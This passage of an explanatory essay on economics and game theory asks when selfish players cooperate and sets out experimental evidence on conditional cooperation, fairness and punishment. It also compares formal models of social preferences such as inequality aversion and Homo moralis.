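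Their best reply is that crowding out makes public spirit look fragile, and it is unwise to rely on something fragile. Brennan and Buchanan call altruistic motives "delicate flowers" and want institutions under which social order does not critically depend on them. Frey can accept that description and draw the opposite conclusion, since strict rules can easily damage fragile motives. They disagree about how much damage strict rules do compared with how much they prevent, and no general principle settles that. The designer can mostly ignore the damage when few people can evade the rule, but it matters much more for a small fine on day-care parents or a tax that officials cannot fully check.

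It also matters whom the rule restrains. These studies looked at parents, students, villagers and taxpayers, whereas public choice theorists mostly want to restrain people in power. If Hume is right that party loyalty already frees politicians from the restraint of honour, they have less virtue for strict rules to destroy than parents at a day-care centre do. The Swiss evidence even supports the public choice side here. The cantons with the most honest taxpayers trusted citizens with more control over politicians, through referendums that can overturn a legislature's decisions.

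Frey would keep sanctions too. Frey writes that a workable constitution has to be strict enough to deter exploitation while still conveying trust. Swiss-style tax law is one attempt to do both. The authorities accept a taxpayer's declaration as honest unless they have grounds for doubt, and they carry the burden of proof if they challenge it. They still audit taxpayers and fine those who cheat.

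## When purely selfish players defect and when they cooperate

A taxpayer who cares only about money will declare all their income if the expected fine is larger than the tax saved. Strong egoism therefore predicts that people cheat if, and only if, they expect to gain from it, which depends on what happens afterwards.

### One round, and large groups

In a single anonymous round, a strong egoist defects in the 3-2-1-0 game and contributes nothing in the public goods game, because the choice has no later consequences for them.

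The economist Mancur Olson applied this reasoning to politics in 1965. He argued, in a passage that Ostrom quotes, that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless the group is quite small or has coercion or some other special device. Many people had assumed the opposite, that those with a common interest would organise to pursue it. Economists came to call his claim the zero contribution thesis.

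Small groups can be an exception because each member's share of the benefit can exceed what that member spends. Suppose each dollar that farmers spend on a shared drainage ditch prevents 5 dollars of flood damage, spread equally among them. With four farmers, each dollar saves the farmer who spends it 1.25 dollars, so even a selfish farmer contributes. With a hundred farmers, it saves that farmer only 5 cents, so no selfish farmer contributes, although the group would still gain 5 dollars for every dollar spent. Air pollution is an extreme case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, one person's polluting less does not matter enough for anyone to notice, including that person.

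### A known last round

Repeating the game does not make strong egoists cooperate if everybody knows when it will end. Suppose two of them play ten rounds. In round ten there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect whatever has happened before. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. Each player ends with 10 dollars, instead of the 20 each would have had if both had cooperated throughout.

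Ostrom points out that for selfish players to defect in every round, each must also understand the game fully and believe that all the others are fully rational. Suppose Row is selfish and thinks Column will either cooperate until Row defects or defect in every round. Row could cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, stopping early if Column defects. This plan earns 21 dollars against a cooperative Column and 9 against one who always defects. Defecting throughout earns 12 dollars against the cooperative Column and 10 against the defector. Cooperating at first is the better of these two plans if Row puts the chance of a cooperative Column above one in ten. A few conditional cooperators, or just a rumour of them, can keep selfish players cooperating until near the end.

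### An uncertain last round

Now suppose that nobody knows which round will be the last. After each round, the game continues with probability δ (delta). Column plays a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for ever.

If Row always cooperates, Row earns R in every round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1−δ), so Row's expected total is R/(1−δ). If Row defects at once, Row earns T in the first round and P in any later ones, for a total of T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

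R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

In the running example this is (3−2)/(3−1), or one half.

| Row's plan against grim trigger | Expected total if δ = 0.4 | Expected total if δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.33 dollars | 10 dollars |
| Always defect | 3.67 dollars | 7 dollars |

Defecting gains Row 1 dollar now and costs 1 dollar in every later round. If the chance of another round is always 0.4, Row expects two-thirds of a later round on average, so defecting gains more than it loses, but at 0.8 Row expects four later rounds, so defecting loses more than it gains. Two strong egoists who both play grim trigger at 0.8 will therefore cooperate for as long as the game lasts, though neither cares what happens to the other. The threat is credible because once both have switched to defecting, neither can gain by switching back alone.

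But cooperation is only one of many possible equilibria. Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible pattern of play that gives each of them more, on average, than they could secure alone. In this game, each player can secure 1 dollar a round alone. Suppose Row cooperates every time while Column defects in every third round. Row would average 1.33 dollars and Column 2.33, and Row would accept this if the alternative were permanent defection.

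Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however likely the game is to continue. If Column will defect in every round whatever Row does, Row loses a dollar each time Row cooperates and gains nothing later. Cooperation between selfish players is therefore possible when δ is at least one half, but not guaranteed. The economist Jean Tirole called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches".

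### Reputation, contracts and mediators

Grim trigger requires the same two players to keep meeting. Reputation can replace these repeated meetings if future partners learn how a player treated past ones. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) gives the example of eBay, where buyers and sellers may live thousands of miles apart and trade only once. A seller who cheats one buyer gets a bad rating, and other buyers then stay away.

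Suppose δ is 0.8 and partners defect for ever against anyone they know to have cheated. Cheating gains a dollar and, if it becomes known, costs an expected 4 dollars later. A selfish player therefore cooperates if the chance of exposure is at least one in four. But records of cheating can fail. A cheat may be able to rejoin under a new name, which is why some communities treat newcomers badly until they have proved themselves. Wolitzky also describes evidence that eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 gave bad ratings to buyers who had rated them badly, which discouraged honest ratings. eBay stopped sellers from doing this in 2008. In theory, observers may also need to know why somebody defected, because otherwise they can't tell a player who is punishing a cheat from another cheat.

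A binding contract can make selfish players cooperate even in a single round. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects will pay the other 1.50 dollars. Defecting on a cooperator now yields 1.50 instead of 3, while cooperating with a cooperator still yields 2. Cooperating with a defector yields 1.50, compared with 1 if both defect, because their payments cancel out. Cooperation is now the dominant strategy. This requires a court that can tell who defected and make them pay. If the court succeeds only some of the time, the payment multiplied by the chance of enforcement must exceed 1 dollar.

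A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. The mediator announces a rule, and each player may then delegate their move to the mediator. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that player. Two players who delegate get 2 dollars each. A player who delegates while the other defects gets 1 dollar, the same as by defecting in person, so delegating is never the worse choice. The players don't need to expect to play again, but they must trust the mediator to follow the rule.

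Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, prove that contracts and mediation can sustain cooperation among selfish players, as can repetition and reputation if there are enough future rounds. They add that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four, since a player who expects the others to refuse a contract or a mediator gains nothing by accepting alone. That player loses nothing either, whereas under repetition, finding out whether the other player will cooperate costs a dollar. This may partly explain why the language models they tested did better with contracts and mediators.

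### What people do when the game may continue

Experimenters can make a match's ending uncertain by having a computer decide at random, after each round, whether the match continues. When a match ends, they pair each subject with someone new for another one. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled such experiments, along with some single-round ones, from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. About three-quarters of the subjects came from papers that Dal Bó, Fréchette or both co-wrote, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data. The table gives the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first round of a match.

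| | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium for selfish players | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium for selfish players | 51 | 49 | 53 |

Beginners cooperate fairly often even where strong egoism predicts defection, but most stop after a few matches. Experience also makes people more sensitive to how likely future rounds are. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in the first match, and from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth.

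In the second row of the table, about half the subjects did not cooperate, though cooperation was an equilibrium. This counts against economists who assume that people will cooperate wherever an equilibrium allows it, as Tirole suggested for firms that collude on prices. In one treatment, nobody cooperated in the first round of the seventh match. That treatment had a δ of 0.75 and payoffs equivalent to those of the running example with S lowered from 0 to −7 dollars. Cooperation was still an equilibrium, because S does not appear in the grim trigger condition.

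S matters because players do not know which strategy the other player is using. Suppose Row thinks that Column plays either grim trigger or permanent defection, and must choose between the same two strategies. With the original payoffs and δ at 0.8, grim trigger earns Row 10 dollars against grim trigger and 4 against permanent defection, while permanent defection earns 7 and 5. Grim trigger is the better choice if Row thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that Column plays it. In the treatment with S at −7, that chance would have to be more than 80 per cent.

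This minimum level of confidence predicts behaviour better than the equilibrium condition alone. By the fifteenth match, 63 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round where the minimum was one half or less, compared with 20 per cent where it was higher. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) also finds it highly predictive, although cooperation does not fall linearly as the minimum rises. Some subjects defect even when conditions strongly favour cooperation. With payoffs equivalent to 3-2-1-0 and δ at 0.9, the minimum is only 11 per cent, yet about 30 per cent of subjects defected in the first round of their seventh match.

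Newer studies ask subjects directly what they expect others to do. In *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gill and Rosokha (2024) found that these beliefs strongly predict who cooperates. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026), 394 students chose among ten strategies with δ at 0.75. In the first match, about half chose a strategy whose expected payoff, given their beliefs about others, was at least 95 per cent of the maximum. Many defectors may thus be pessimistic about other people rather than bad at planning ahead.

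Cooperation in the experiments also depended heavily on meeting the same person again. John Duffy and Jack Ochs used payoffs equivalent to 3-2-1-0 with δ at 0.9. Cooperation rose slightly with experience when partners stayed together for a whole match. When subjects instead met an anonymous member of a group of 6 or 14 in each round, cooperation fell to about the level expected in one-round games. In theory those groups could have cooperated, because a single defection can spread from partner to partner until it hurts the person who started it, but hardly anyone seems to have relied on this. Telling subjects their partner's last action did not raise cooperation significantly, but telling them the average payoff in the partner's previous pairing did.

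### Telling a selfish cooperator from a caring one

Selfish players may cooperate when the future matters enough, so cooperation in those conditions is weak evidence of a player's motives. Anna Dreber and colleagues compared people's play in repeated dilemmas with how much money they gave away in a dictator game, where one person divides a sum and the other has no say. Generous people cooperated more only in dilemmas where cooperation could not be an equilibrium for selfish players. Where it could be, most players said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run.

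A better test is to remove the selfish reason to cooperate, as a known last round does, and see whether cooperation survives. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, compared matches of exactly eight rounds with matches that had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. Among experienced players, first-round cooperation was about 80 per cent in both. In round eight, it was below 20 per cent when players knew the match was ending but remained high when it might continue.

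Some of those late defectors may have been afraid that their partner would defect, rather than greedy. Aoyagi and colleagues also asked players how likely their partner was to cooperate in round eight. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, the average answer was below 60 per cent with a known ending and above 95 per cent without one. A conditional cooperator with the lower expectation might defect too. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens removed this fear by letting one player choose a separate reply to each move the other might make, depending on whether the round was the last. Few players cooperated in the last round, even in reply to cooperation. This is stronger evidence of selfish motives than a general fall in cooperation at the end.

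Secrecy also removes the selfish reason to cooperate. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reviews experiments confirming that people cooperate more when others can observe their choices. In Kampala, Uganda, James Habyarimana and colleagues had people play a dictator game with members of their own and other ethnic groups. Givers favoured their own group only when the recipient could see who they were, which suggests that they feared punishment more than they felt special affection. But people who are watched may also give out of shame, which is not a concern for money. How much people give when nobody can know is therefore better evidence of caring than how much more they give when watched.

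Defection is harder to interpret when enforcement weakens, because a player who cares about their partner may defect too. Under the contract with a 1.50-dollar payment, a strong egoist defects once the chance of enforcement falls below two-thirds, since the expected payment is then less than the dollar gained. A player who values the partner's dollars at a quarter of their own cooperates until the chance falls below about 44 per cent. If enforcement disappears, both defect. An observer could tell them apart only when the chance of enforcement is between these two thresholds, where the egoist defects and the other player cooperates.

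## What people do in experiments

Strong egoism predicts best when people compete for money. Ostrom notes that in laboratory auctions and markets, subjects miss the predicted outcome in the first round but come close to it by the fifth.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer proposes how to split a sum, say 10 dollars, with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it that way, and if not, both get nothing. A strong egoist accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who expects to face one offers as little as possible. In practice, proposers offer about 40 per cent, and many responders reject much lower offers.

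When several responders compete for one offer, proposers offer far less than they would to a single responder, and responders rarely refuse, according to *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of three decades of research. Suppose a proposer offers 30 cents out of 10 dollars to a responder who hates unequal splits. If she is the only responder, she can reject the offer and leave the proposer with nothing. If she expects a rival to accept, rejecting it only gives the rival the 30 cents, so she may as well accept. She then acts like a strong egoist, although her preferences haven't changed.

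### Ostrom's seven findings

The results are very different in public goods games. In 2000, Ostrom listed seven findings that experimenters had replicated so often that she thought any theory must explain them. The right-hand column gives the prediction for strong egoists who know the other players are strong egoists too.

| What players do | What strong egoism predicts |
|---|---|
| They contribute 40 to 60 per cent of their money in a single round, or in the first of several | They contribute nothing |
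| They contribute less in later rounds, but well above zero, and over 70 per cent give nothing in an announced last round | They contribute nothing in any round |
| They are more likely to cooperate if they believe others will | Their beliefs about others make no difference |
| They tend to cooperate more as they learn the game better | They learn to contribute nothing |
| They contribute much more after talking face to face, even in the last round | Talk makes no difference, because nobody can enforce a promise |
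| They pay to punish people who contribute less than average, even in the last round | They never pay to punish |
| They respond to context, such as how the experimenter describes the situation | They respond only to their own payoffs |

The fourth finding is the weakest. Mark Isaac and colleagues gave experienced players games of 10, 40 or 60 rounds with a known ending, and contributions fell more slowly in the longer games. Ostrom concludes that people learn to cooperate for longer. But a selfish player who hopes to keep others contributing also has more reason to contribute with 50 rounds left than with five. And in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, experience reduced cooperation in games where selfish players could not sustain it.

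The effect of discussion is harder to explain with strong egoism. When players can talk, they work out the best joint plan, extract promises from each other and scold the group when contributions fall short, even though they could use the discussion to trick others into contributing. They cooperate much less when they can only signal a promise through a computer.

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied promises in a two-player game. Player 1 could end the game with 5 dollars each, or trust player 2. If trusted, player 2 could take 14 dollars and leave player 1 with nothing, or share by taking 10 dollars and giving player 1 a five-in-six chance of 12. A player 1 who trusted and got nothing could not tell whether player 2 had shared. Player 2 could send a message first. Of those who promised to share, 79 per cent did, compared with 33 per cent of those who made no promise. People who already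 meant to share may have been more likely to promise, so the promises may not explain the whole difference. Even so, most of those who promised gave up 4 dollars that they could have taken without anyone knowing.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) found that players punish free riders heavily, even though punishing costs them money and brings them no material gain. The further a player's contribution falls below the group's standard, the more the others punish that player.

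### Rejected offers and gifts to strangers

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* pools 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 per cent on average, and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. Generous offers are weak evidence against strong egoism, since a selfish proposer may fear rejection. Rejections are much better evidence. Turning down 2 dollars out of 10 in a single anonymous round is neither materially selfish nor kind, since the responder gives up 2 dollars to deprive a stranger of 8.

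In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject an offer. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) cites Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, in which dictators gave away 28.3 per cent of the money on average and 36 per cent of them gave nothing. Fear of rejection can therefore explain some of what proposers offer in the ultimatum game, but probably not all of it.

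How much dictators give depends on the options they have. FORRT's *Dictator games* records that Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis and found it robust, with one important exception: they found a significant effect of letting dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it, where Engel had found none. When subjects can only give, some may do so because giving seems to be expected.

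Jason Dana and colleagues found that people were less likely to share equally when they could avoid learning what the other player would get. Dictators in their experiment chose either 6 dollars for themselves and 1 for the other player, or 5 dollars each. When they could see both payoffs, 74 per cent chose the equal split. Other dictators faced the same choice but had to click a box to see the other player's payoff. Half of them clicked, and 37.5 per cent chose the equal split. One explanation is that people avoid looking so that they can still think of themselves as fair. However, Fehr and Charness cite later studies of about 6,400 people in which this motive explained at most a minority of the decisions not to look.

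Behaviour also varies between societies. Proposers in some small-scale societies offer less than the 40 to 50 per cent usual in industrialised countries, but Larney and colleagues report that no society fits the prediction of near-zero offers. *Social preferences across different populations* describes research that used five measures of a community's involvement in markets and found higher offers where involvement was greater. This is only a correlation, and trade may flourish where people already treat strangers fairly.

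### How many people are selfish

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) set out to measure the differences between people that averages hide. They put 44 Zurich students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Every token contributed to a common project returned 0.4 tokens to each group member. Each student first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do. The students then filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each group, the researchers randomly picked one student whose contribution they took from the table, and used the first choices of the other three.

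A strong egoist enters zero in all 21 rows. Thirteen students, or about 30 per cent, did this. Twenty-two, or half, gave more when the others gave more. Most of these gave somewhat less than the others, and only four matched them exactly. Six gave more as the others' average rose to about 10 tokens, and less as it rose further. The last three fitted none of these patterns. The students played only once, so they could not have been building a reputation.

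Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled more than 7,000 observations from 17 replications. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern, and free riding was frequent. Very few people made contributions that were both substantial and independent of what others did.

This mix could explain why contributions fall over time. In the game with four players and 10 dollars each, suppose three players contribute the average of what their groupmates gave in the previous round, while the fourth always gives nothing. If the three start at 10 dollars, they each give 6.67, 4.44 and 2.96 over the next three rounds, although nobody's preferences have changed. Contributions can fall even without a free rider. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline to people who want to contribute a bit less than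 others do. If all four players give 80 per cent of the previous average, each player's contribution falls from 10 dollars to 8 and then to 6.40.

But the same person may be a conditional cooperator in one game and a free rider in another. In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2022), Gächter, Lee and Sefton had 138 Americans play eight online Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the second player responds to the first player's move. Only 13 per cent defected in all eight games whatever the first player did, and another 13 per cent were conditional cooperators in all eight. The other 74 per cent changed strategy at least once. They were less likely to return cooperation when defecting paid more, and more likely to return it when defecting would hurt the first player more. The 30 per cent of free riders in Zurich may therefore include people who would have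 cooperated if defecting had paid less.

Researchers look for people who are selfish at any price by offering each subject many ways of dividing money, including some in which helping or hurting another person costs very little. The next table gives the results that Fehr and Charness collected from studies using one such test. Altruists value other people's payoffs whether they are ahead or behind. Inequality-averse people will pay to help someone who has less than they do and to reduce the payoff of someone who has more.

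| Type | Share of students (five samples) | Share of the wider population (four samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Inequality-averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Envious or spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% |

The wider samples come from Denmark, Germany and the United States. In three more samples, from Denmark and Switzerland, an algorithm sorted people into groups without a preset number of groups, and classed between 15 and 33 per cent as "predominantly selfish". Fehr and Charness conclude that purely self-interested people are a minority.

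That conclusion is sound for these populations, but we can infer little from it about how much the majority will sacrifice. In an experiment by Charness and Matthew Rabin, only half the students would take 375 instead of 400 so that another person got 750 instead of 400. Some who refused may have disliked ending up with less than the other person, but many people who are not strong egoists care much more about their own money than about a stranger's.

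### Confusion, observation and small stakes

A player who misunderstands a public goods game may contribute by mistake. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues tested this in 2016 by having people play with computers, so nobody else could benefit from their contributions. About half were still classified as conditional cooperators, about the same share as in games with people.

Wang and colleagues replied in 2024 with experiments in which subjects had to answer a quiz on the rules correctly before starting. They classed no more than 4 per cent of subjects as misunderstanding the game. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that in one of the two experiments, 74 per cent of those who passed the quiz then failed the comprehension question that Burton-Chellew had used. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) also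 objected, in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*. Consistent with Wang and colleagues' view, other researchers found that telling some players which choices would earn the most for themselves and for the group made no significant difference to contributions.

Confusion is also a rival explanation for the decline in contributions. Players usually see both their groupmates' contributions and their own earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation...*, separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 people in Switzerland. They concluded that contributions fall mainly because confused players learn which choices earn them more, and less because cooperators become disappointed.

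Public goods experiments probably overstate the number of conditional cooperators, but nobody has settled by how much. Confusion is a less plausible explanation in simpler games. A responder who rejects 2 dollars can see that accepting would leave her richer. The players in Gächter and colleagues' eight games answered questions about the payoffs before each game, and they took account of the harm they would do to the other player. Someone who had only misread their own payoffs would have no reason to consider that harm.

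Subjects might also be generous because the experimenter is watching. In 1994, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran a dictator game in which even the experimenter could not tell who had given what, and giving fell by about half. However, later research suggests that their procedure made some subjects doubt whether the recipient existed. Fehr and Charness cite other experiments with dictator, ultimatum and trust games in which hiding choices from the experimenter had only small, statistically insignificant effects.

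People also make fair offers when much more than 10 dollars is at stake. Lisa Cameron ran ultimatum games in Indonesia for sums worth about three months' wages, and 56 per cent of proposers still offered between 40 and 50 per cent of the money. Larney and colleagues combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants and found that higher stakes lowered the share offered by almost nothing in the ultimatum game (0.02 standard deviations) and by a small amount in the dictator game (0.14). The effect in the dictator game was larger when the stakes differed more.

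This gives some support to Kavka's view that people become more selfish as the cost of generosity rises. The ultimatum offers are weak evidence against his view, because a selfish proposer with three months' wages at stake has good reason to fear rejection. Some studies do find that proposers offer a smaller share at high stakes, as they did when Steffen Andersen and colleagues raised the sum from 20 to 20,000 rupees (about 410 dollars) in north-east India. Subjects in most of these experiments divide money that the researchers have just given them. Dictators keep more for themselves when they have earned the money, as people usually have outside the laboratory.

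Critics also object that most subjects are students. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact figures, but it doesn't support strong egoism, because the students in Fehr and Charness's table are more selfish than the wider population.

### Workers, officials and voters

Laboratory results may not apply to people who run firms or governments, because a student dividing 10 dollars has no shareholders, competitors or superiors. Field studies partly address this objection.

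Alain Cohn and colleagues hired people in pairs to sell promotional cards for nightclubs over two weekends. They paid everyone 12 euros an hour on the first weekend. On the second, they cut the wage to 9 euros for both workers in some pairs, for one worker in others, and for neither in the rest. Workers sold 15 per cent less when both had their wages cut, but a worker whose wage alone was cut sold 34 per cent less. The job was a one-off, so working hard could not earn anyone a longer contract. A strong egoist on 9 euros an hour would not care what the other worker earned.

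This evidence is about employees, and their employers may be different. Competition can also make fair-minded managers act selfishly, as it does with responders who compete for an offer. A manager willing to pay more for a cleaner process may not do so if rivals will undercut the firm.

People's behaviour in a game can help predict how well they do a public job. Devesh Rustagi and Michael Kosfeld studied village leaders in Ethiopia who monitor communal forests and punish free riders. In an experiment, the leaders could pay to punish a stranger for how that person had treated somebody else. Villages whose leaders behaved more prosocially in the experiment had significantly better forests, even after the researchers allowed for other explanations.

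Strong egoism also has trouble explaining why people vote. Some may vote because they would be ashamed to admit that they hadn't. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues left flyers at people's homes announcing a survey the next day, and some flyers added that the survey would ask whether the residents had voted. Households that received the added notice were 20 percentage points less likely to open the door. This result counts against strong egoism, but not against the broader kind in which a person's own welfare includes being respected.

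Vote-buying in Paraguay is harder to explain by shame, because the ballot is secret and a selfish voter could take the bribe and vote for somebody else. Frederico Finan and Laura Schechter found that the middlemen who hand out the money target voters who feel bound to return a favour. Voters who scored one standard deviation higher on reciprocity in a trust game were 44 per cent more likely to be approached. The middlemen were relying on the same trait that the game measured.

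About 2.5 million men had volunteered for the British Army by December 1915, despite the risk of being killed. Social pressure to enlist was strong. Young women handed white feathers, a mark of cowardice, to men in civilian clothes, and volunteering rose by a third in the ten days after newspapers first reported the practice in an area. In the United States during the Second World War, draft dodging by the rich made their poorer neighbours less willing to volunteer, much as conditional cooperators in a public goods game become less willing to contribute when others free-ride.

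### Does studying economics make people selfish?

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan argued in 1993 that studying economics discourages cooperation. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, economics students defected about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 39 per cent for other students. The gap could arise because the courses change people or because selfish people choose the courses.

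Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier tried to separate the two explanations using records from the University of Zurich, where students could donate to two social funds each semester. They found that studying economics did not make students give less, and attributed the difference between economists and others to the kind of people who chose the subject.

Economists may also have different ideas of fairness. In experiments on dividing money, Fehr and colleagues found that non-economists cared more about equality, relative to the group's total payoff, than economists did. Fehr and Charness point out that training could change what people consider fair without making them care less about fairness. An economics student who keeps 8 dollars out of 10 because she did most of the work may be following a rule that she would also accept if the other person had done more. A dictator game could reveal that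 rule if both players first worked for the money, but not if nobody had earned it.

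## How concern for others changes the game

Many people return cooperation and refuse unfair offers, but to predict what they will do in a new game, an economist needs a formula that converts the dollars in each cell into utility. The simplest formula, altruism, adds a fixed fraction of the other player's dollars to one's own. In the 3-2-1-0 game, cooperating costs 1 dollar and gives the partner 2, so an altruist cooperates if the fraction is at least one half. But this altruist cooperates just as readily with somebody who is certain to defect, which few people do. Economists have proposed several alternatives, and a good way to distinguish them is to compare what they predict a player will do when the partner is certain to defect.

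### Disliking unequal outcomes

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people are selfish, while others dislike having more or less than the people they are playing with. With two players, a player's utility is

own dollars − α × (dollars behind the other player) − β × (dollars ahead of the other player).

The weight α (alpha) measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β (beta) how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. Someone with a β of 0.5 who is ahead doesn't mind whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player. Someone with an α of 4 who is behind would give up a dollar to make the player ahead lose $1.25.

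| Outcome | Dollars (Row, Column) | Row's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Row defects, Column cooperates | 3, 0 | 3 − 3β |
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Row cooperates, Column defects | 0, 3 | −3α |

If Column cooperates, Row does best by cooperating when 2 ≥ 3 − 3β, that is, when β is at least one third. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and at most 0 by cooperating, so Row does best by defecting whatever the weights are.

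When both players have a β of at least one third, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. It has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each player will cooperate only if confident enough that the other will. If only one player has such a β, the other defects whatever the first does, and mutual defection is again the only equilibrium.

Moving in turn makes cooperation easier to achieve. A selfish first player who knows that the second has a β above one third should cooperate, because the second will then cooperate too, and the first will get 2 dollars instead of 1.

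A high α makes cooperation riskier here, because a player who cooperates with a defector ends up 3 dollars behind. But in a public goods game with punishment, players with a high α are willing to pay to lower free riders' earnings to match their own, and this threat can make selfish players contribute.

### A bonus for mutual cooperation

A cruder formula adds a fixed bonus, b, to a player's utility when both players cooperate, and leaves the other three outcomes unchanged. Such a player cooperates with a cooperator when R + b exceeds T. In the running example, R is 2 and T is 3, so the bonus must be worth more than 1 dollar. Against a defector, the player can't earn the bonus and so defects. Two players like this also face a game with two equilibria. The bonus quantifies Sen's suggestion that committed players act as if they ranked mutual cooperation above exploiting a partner.

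The bonus and the dislike of inequality predict different behaviour when the payoffs change. If every payoff is multiplied by 1,000, a player with a β of 0.4 still returns cooperation, because the gap between the players grows by the same factor as the gain from defecting. A player whose bonus stays at 2 dollars defects. In this respect the bonus is closer to Kavka's view that people become more selfish as the stakes rise.

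Inequality aversion fits another finding better than the bonus does. In the eight games that Gächter and colleagues ran, players were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would hurt the first player more. If S falls from 0 to −3 dollars, the β that a player needs to return cooperation drops from one third to one sixth, but the bonus needed is still 1 dollar.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

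Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a player who is torn between self-interest and a version of Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only as one could want everybody to act. They reached the formula by asking which preferences evolution would favour. Write π(x, y) for a player's material payoff from doing x when the other does y. The player's utility is then

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

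The second term is the payoff the player would get if the other player also did x. The weight κ (kappa) runs from 0, which is strong egoism, to 1, which is pure morality. The player does not believe that the other player will copy them.

In the 3-2-1-0 game, cooperating with a cooperator gives 2, while defecting gives 3(1 − κ) + κ, or 3 − 2κ. Against a defector, cooperating gives 2κ and defecting gives 1. In both cases, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when κ is at least one half, and it is the dominant strategy when κ is above one half.

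The next table gives each player's utility for sample weights, with the better choice in bold.

| Player | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect on a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect on a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong egoist | 2 | **3** | 0 | **1** |
| Inequality-averse (α = 1, β = 0.6) | **2** | 1.2 | −3 | **1** |
| Mutual-cooperation bonus (b = 1.5) | **3.5** | 3 | 0 | **1** |
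| Homo moralis (κ = 0.6) | **2** | 1.8 | **1.2** | 1 |

The two thresholds for κ coincide because defecting gains 1 dollar whether the other player cooperates or defects. The thresholds differ in Alger and Weibull's dilemma, which has payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Two players with the same κ both defect if κ is at most one quarter and both cooperate if it is at least two thirds. Between those values they choose at random, and the chance of cooperating rises with κ.

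Homo moralis behaves like an altruist in the running example, since both need a weight of one half. They behave differently in a game that Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull. Two players earn nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, whoever picks the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. In a country where everyone always picks the first action, a visiting altruist would pick the second so that the host gets 2. A strong egoist would also pick the second, to get the 1. A Homo moralis visitor with a κ of 1 would toss a coin, because that would earn the most if everybody did it, but the host would then get only 1 on average, less than from meeting the egoist.

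### Intentions and mistakes

All these formulas depend on what players do or earn, and leave out why the other player acted. In 1993 the economist Matthew Rabin proposed that people want to be kind to those who mean well by them and to hurt those who mean them harm. If Column cooperates when defecting would have earned Column more, Row can take this as kindness and return it, but Row wants to retaliate if Column defects to exploit Row.

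Sally Blount found evidence that intentions matter. Responders in her ultimatum game demanded significantly more when the proposer had chosen the offer than when a random device had. Some rejected unequal offers even from the device, so they also disliked inequality itself. Fehr and Schmidt accept that a person's α may therefore differ between the two situations.

Rabin's model predicts behaviour poorly when players move in turn. According to Fehr and Schmidt, it predicts that the second player may cooperate even after the first has defected, and that the second player never both returns cooperation and punishes defection in equilibrium. Experiments show almost the reverse. Later models of reciprocity avoid this problem.

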